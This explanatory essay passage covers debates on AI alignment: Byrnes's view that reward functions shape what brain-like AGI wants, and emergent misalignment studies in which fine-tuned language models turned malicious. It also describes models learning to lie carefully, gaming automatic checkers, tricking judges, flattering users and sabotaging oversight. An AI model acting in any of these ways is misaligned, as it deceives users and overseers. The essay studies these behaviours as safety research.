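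The essay's point about attention is a better answer to Byrnes. Cardiologists and the engineers who build sea walls seldom compete for the same law or grant, but people working on different AI risks often do. The essay gives the example of limits on the open release of models, which might help keep a dangerous AI under control but could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. But the authors don't show that fear of extinction has crowded out other work, and they accept that some rules, such as keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command, serve both purposes.

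### Cooperation between similar minds

Richards doesn't appear to have made a fuller public case about takeover since 2023. The closest he has come is the Google paper on predictive intelligence, which concerns when AI agents would cooperate. He now also works at Google, on the Paradigms of Intelligence team that his co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas founded, according to the McGill Reporter's *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award* (2026).

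Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as the world around them. Their simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But an agent that knows it is playing its own copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it is choosing between 3 points and 1, and it cooperates.

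The players need not be identical. If *p* is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

This gives some mathematical support to Richards's belief that very intelligent agents would cooperate, but the support depends on whom they would cooperate with. The paper's examples of similar agents include AIs built from the same base model. Copies of one AI spread across several servers, as in Shah's scenario, would easily pass the 71 percent mark. A superintelligence might expect people to reason much less like itself, even if it had learned from their writing.

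## Does the choice of loss function decide what an AI will want?

The choice of loss function doesn't by itself decide what an AI will want, and Byrnes doesn't say that it does. He argues that if an AI learns as the brain does, its reward function is the most important thing its programmers can choose, and that nobody knows how to choose it. Later experiments on language models suggest that he was right about how little people know. They also show that a model's behavior depends heavily on what it learned earlier.

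### The argument from the brain

Byrnes thinks more than 90 percent of the brain learns during a person's lifetime, and he calls this part the *learning subsystem*. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the *steering subsystem*. It supplies innate drives such as hunger, which serve as the brain's reward function.

In 2016, Adam Marblestone proposed that evolution had given the brain many specialized cost functions. In Asterisk magazine, he gives the example that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, though their learning subsystems have much the same structure. On Byrnes's account, the difference comes from the steering subsystem, which might draw a young squirrel's attention to acorns and a child's to faces and voices.

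Scientists may well understand the learning subsystem first, because most of them study it. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists whose work is close to AI investigate how the brain's loss functions change its learning algorithms, but rarely ask what those loss functions are. He sees the same imbalance in AI, and guesses in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

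If Richards and his colleagues succeed, somebody who doesn't know what makes people friendly, lazy or loyal could still build a machine that learns as well as a person. Byrnes expects the machine to have none of these traits unless its builders also give it human-like loss functions. A learning algorithm can be trained to pursue almost any goal. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. With a different reward function, he says, it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces.

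Suicide chess also changes some of the rules of chess, so Byrnes's later example is cleaner. A program rewarded with +1 for winning at the board game Reversi and −1 for losing gets better and better at winning. If the two numbers are swapped, it gets better at losing, although the legal moves are the same.

The last step in the argument is that no scientific theory can identify which loss functions would make an AGI try to do what someone wants it to do. People could therefore learn how to build a powerful AI before they learn how to give it acceptable goals.

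### How a reward changes a learner

In many reinforcement learners, the reward enters through a *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *s′* is the situation after it acts, and *r* is the reward it gets in between. *V* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than the agent estimated, so it raises *V*(*s*) and becomes more likely to act the same way again. If δ is negative, it does the opposite. The agent's *critic* makes the estimates, and its *actor* chooses the actions.

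Suppose the agent values a position at 0.2 and then makes a move that wins the game. The reward is 1, and no more reward will follow because the game is over. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, the position's value rises to 0.28. With the rewards swapped, the same move brings a reward of −1, the error is −1.2, and the position's value falls to 0.08.

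The effect then spreads to earlier moves. In the next game under the original reward, a position worth 0.1 leads to the one now worth 0.28. The move earns no reward, but with γ at 0.9 the error δ is 0.9 × 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.152, so the earlier position gains value too. AlphaZero trains its estimates on the final results of games, not with this formula, but swapping its rewards would have the same effect. Some dopamine neurons respond much as δ does, which is one reason researchers compare the brain to this kind of learner.

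### Three questions about loss functions

Writing the reward for a board game is easy because a computer can determine exactly who won. Byrnes asks which loss functions, in an AI with learning algorithms like the brain's, would produce an AGI that tries to bring about a world of human flourishing, peace and justice. That goal is much harder to score, and nobody knows which loss functions would produce such an AGI. Nobody knows the answer to his less demanding question either, which is what loss functions would produce an AGI that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity.

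His remaining question is which loss functions lie behind human friendship, envy, desire for status and sense of justice, and how they produce the behavior. He thinks this one is probably easier to answer. These instincts appear in every culture, so he presumes that they come from innate drives, which scientists can study. An answer would give AI designers a recipe for humanlike moral intuitions. Given how people behave, Byrnes doesn't find that entirely reassuring, but he considers it a possible starting point.

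Even simple goals are difficult to train into an AI. Byrnes points out that penalizing an AI for lying is the same as penalizing it for getting caught lying, though only the first sounds like a good idea. The penalty can only apply when somebody or something detects the lie, so the AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to lie more carefully.

Programs have exploited such gaps for years. A graduate student once used an evolutionary algorithm to produce players for five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, selecting for winning. One player made moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, which counted as a win.

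### Does the design of the learner matter more?

A commenter on *Response to Blake Richards* thought Byrnes was focusing on the wrong thing. They argued that whether an AI is dangerous depends much more on its architecture than on its loss function, and that probably no loss function would stay safe under unlimited optimization.

Byrnes replied that it depends on what counts as architecture. He doesn't care whether a transformer has 96 layers or 112. He thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI has a model of the world, an actor and a critic, but these parts have losses of their own. For example, the world model reduces its errors in predicting what the AI will sense, and the critic reduces its errors in predicting reward.

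The commenter said that there is "probably" no safe loss function, and Byrnes would change that to "maybe." Almost no humans want to exterminate humanity, and he is skeptical that a much smarter human with the same instincts and life experience would reliably come to want that. But he says that mainly he doesn't know.

The commenter then restated the case, saying that whatever reward function Byrnes chose, they could design an agent that earned a huge reward and also destroyed the world. But they said some agent designs would be useful with the right reward function and would never destroy the world with any reward function.

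Byrnes agreed that nobody can predict what an agent will do from its reward function alone, but his question had already specified the learner by asking about algorithms like the brain's. He thought designing an agent that is safe under every reward was trivial if the agent could be very weak. If it had to be powerful enough to be AGI, he thought the commenter was claiming a complete solution to AI safety, and he wanted to see the details.

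The commenter had a point. The AlphaZero comparison changes only the reward and keeps the learner fixed, so it shows that the reward can make an enormous difference, but not that it matters more than the learner's design.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, objects to calling a loss function "aligned" at all. He asks what we should expect to see if someone announces a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. A loss function produces numbers that the training process uses to change the AI's parameters. The AI doesn't read it as instructions and obey them. Turner would rather hear how the designers want the AI to think, and why they expect a particular loss to make it think that way.

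One reader answered that it is still useful to ask whether bad behavior would get a high loss, because training tends to correct high-loss behavior.

Turner's criticism mostly doesn't apply to Byrnes's questions, since he asks which loss functions would *result in* an AGI with certain aims. But Turner's distinction helps explain how a well-chosen reward could still fail. In an example Byrnes has since given, part of a reward function has never been triggered, so it has had no influence on what the AI wants. A sufficiently self-aware AI might then delete that part, even if its designers had included it for the situation the AI was about to meet.

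Byrnes therefore doesn't claim that the right loss function would solve alignment. Replying to the commenter, he "enthusiastically" endorsed keeping in mind that no suitable loss function may exist, and welcomed safety ideas unrelated to loss functions.

### Training a language model on bad advice

Language models offer an indirect test, since Byrnes was writing about a different kind of learner. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers can then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss still measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so researchers can keep the same loss function and change only the examples.

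Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an insecure answer. The model then began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then tested them with 44 prompts that might bring out bad behavior. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly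 misaligned, but the correct answers did not.

Whether this counts against Byrnes depends on what the loss function includes. If it is only the formula, the result does count against him, because the formula stayed the same while the model's behavior changed completely. But the examples also help determine the number that training reduces, as the target time did for the walking-time program. In that sense, Wang and colleagues did change the loss, and their results fit Byrnes's view that changing the loss can transform a model.

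The loss doesn't explain why a model fine-tuned on bad car advice would suggest bank robbery, since nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded it for recommending crimes. Wang and colleagues looked inside the model for an explanation and found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona", which is strongest on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned copies.

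They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Imitating a malicious character helps the model predict bad advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. If they are right, the same fine-tuning could have quite different effects on a model that had learned different characters.

The apparent purpose of the examples also matters. Betley and colleagues found that the model did not become broadly misaligned if they told it the insecure code was for educational purposes.

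Some bad examples also do more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned, while such answers were very rare before the fine-tuning. The researchers estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment, then retrained the model without some of them. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another, so a designer can't fully judge a set of training data without considering which model will learn from it.

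Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the Reversi example, in which a program with its rewards swapped simply learns to lose. They used reinforcement learning to train some copies of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded accurate answers, and others with a grader that rewarded inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy learned to give wrong answers, but they also became misaligned in ways the grader had not rewarded. In their written reasoning, some mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

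Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code undid the damage, reducing its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. Their test was also easier than a real case would be, because they already knew what bad behavior to look for.

### Four signals and four kinds of misbehavior

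In August 2026, Byrnes addressed loss functions in language models directly, proposing that each main training signal tends to produce its own kind of misbehavior.

| Training signal | Misbehavior Byrnes expects | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Any human vice in the training text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", urging a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
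| An automatic checker, such as a test that code must pass | Satisfying the checker at any cost, like a genie that takes wishes literally | OpenAI's Hugging Face hacking incident |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge, especially on hard tasks | Models that try to look successful when they aren't |

He counts emergent misalignment as an example of the first kind. As a rule of thumb, he expects more of a given signal to produce more of the matching misbehavior. He also says language models aren't his main area and that he relies on other people's reports. The categories can mix, and one model may misbehave differently depending on which kind of test it seems to be taking. The scheme covers only how models behave, and he leaves open whether they have deeper motives.

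Some of the evidence fits. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly malicious like the models trained on bad advice.

But a commenter noted that imitation can't explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other chatbots of its time, which had also learned by imitation. Byrnes himself added that if developers train a second model to predict the recorded output of a model that ruthlessly satisfies automatic checkers, the second model may become just as ruthless. It would then misbehave in the way he associates with checkers, even though its loss is next-token prediction. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing where its examples came from as well as how it was scored in training.

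### The search for the brain's social drives

Byrnes has spent years on his question about human social instincts. It is difficult partly because the steering subsystem is mostly fixed at birth and cannot contain concepts a person learns later. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire, even though the hypothalamus contains no concept of a scientist.

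Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If certain thoughts regularly come before a reaction such as laughter or fear, a Thought Assessor learns the connection. Those thoughts can then help set off the reaction, even when they involve concepts that did not exist when the drive behind it evolved.

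In 2025, Byrnes described one social drive in detail and called it *Approval Reward*. If a friend is paying attention to you and feels good, you feel good too, so you want them to like you and what you do. Just imagining their reaction also triggers the reward. Byrnes thinks this is why people follow social norms and take pride in doing so when nobody is watching. He suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day.

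He explains what this means for AI in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to want people to notice it following the rules, which is different from wanting to follow them. The button responds only to what the programmer can see, whereas Approval Reward responds partly to a person's own thoughts. Approval Reward could therefore make honesty rewarding in itself, and so help with the problem of penalizing lies.

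Language models imitate people, so they already show some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it will last as they become more powerful. Reinforcement learning agents won't have anything like it unless programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how. This is why he wants a field that draws on neuroscience and AI to design reward functions. He thinks a proof that no suitable reward function exists would also be useful.

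A reader found a gap in Byrnes's account of how people come to punish those who break norms. Punishing liars can win approval once people know that it shows you value honesty. But before anyone had seen such a punishment, nobody would have expected approval for it, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes accepted the objection and suggested that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse. Others learn to read that anger as a sign of what a person values, and only then can it win approval. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out part of the mechanism.

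Marblestone thinks Byrnes's picture is broadly right and cites several pieces of evidence. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had built many specific drives there. When a young songbird practices, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the song it heard from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A reward can therefore depend on a learned memory and on the social situation.

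This supports the idea that brains compute complicated rewards internally, but not yet the particular circuits Byrnes proposes. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and adds that it will be of little use to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. Even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

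In July 2026, Byrnes published long notes on what might happen if programmers gave an AGI such drives. An AGI that cared only about how people feel might decide to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward could restrain it by making it care about people's preferences and its own good character, but Byrnes doesn't know how strong each drive should be. He also worries that honesty might depend on at least a slight chance of getting caught, which a very powerful AI would no longer face. After arguing both sides, he concludes that some virtues can survive great differences in power, but only with the right setup.

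Byrnes currently prefers a plan to build an AGI that enjoys working out the truth about the dangers of AI and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also warns against simply copying human drives. An AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might lead it to behave quite differently.
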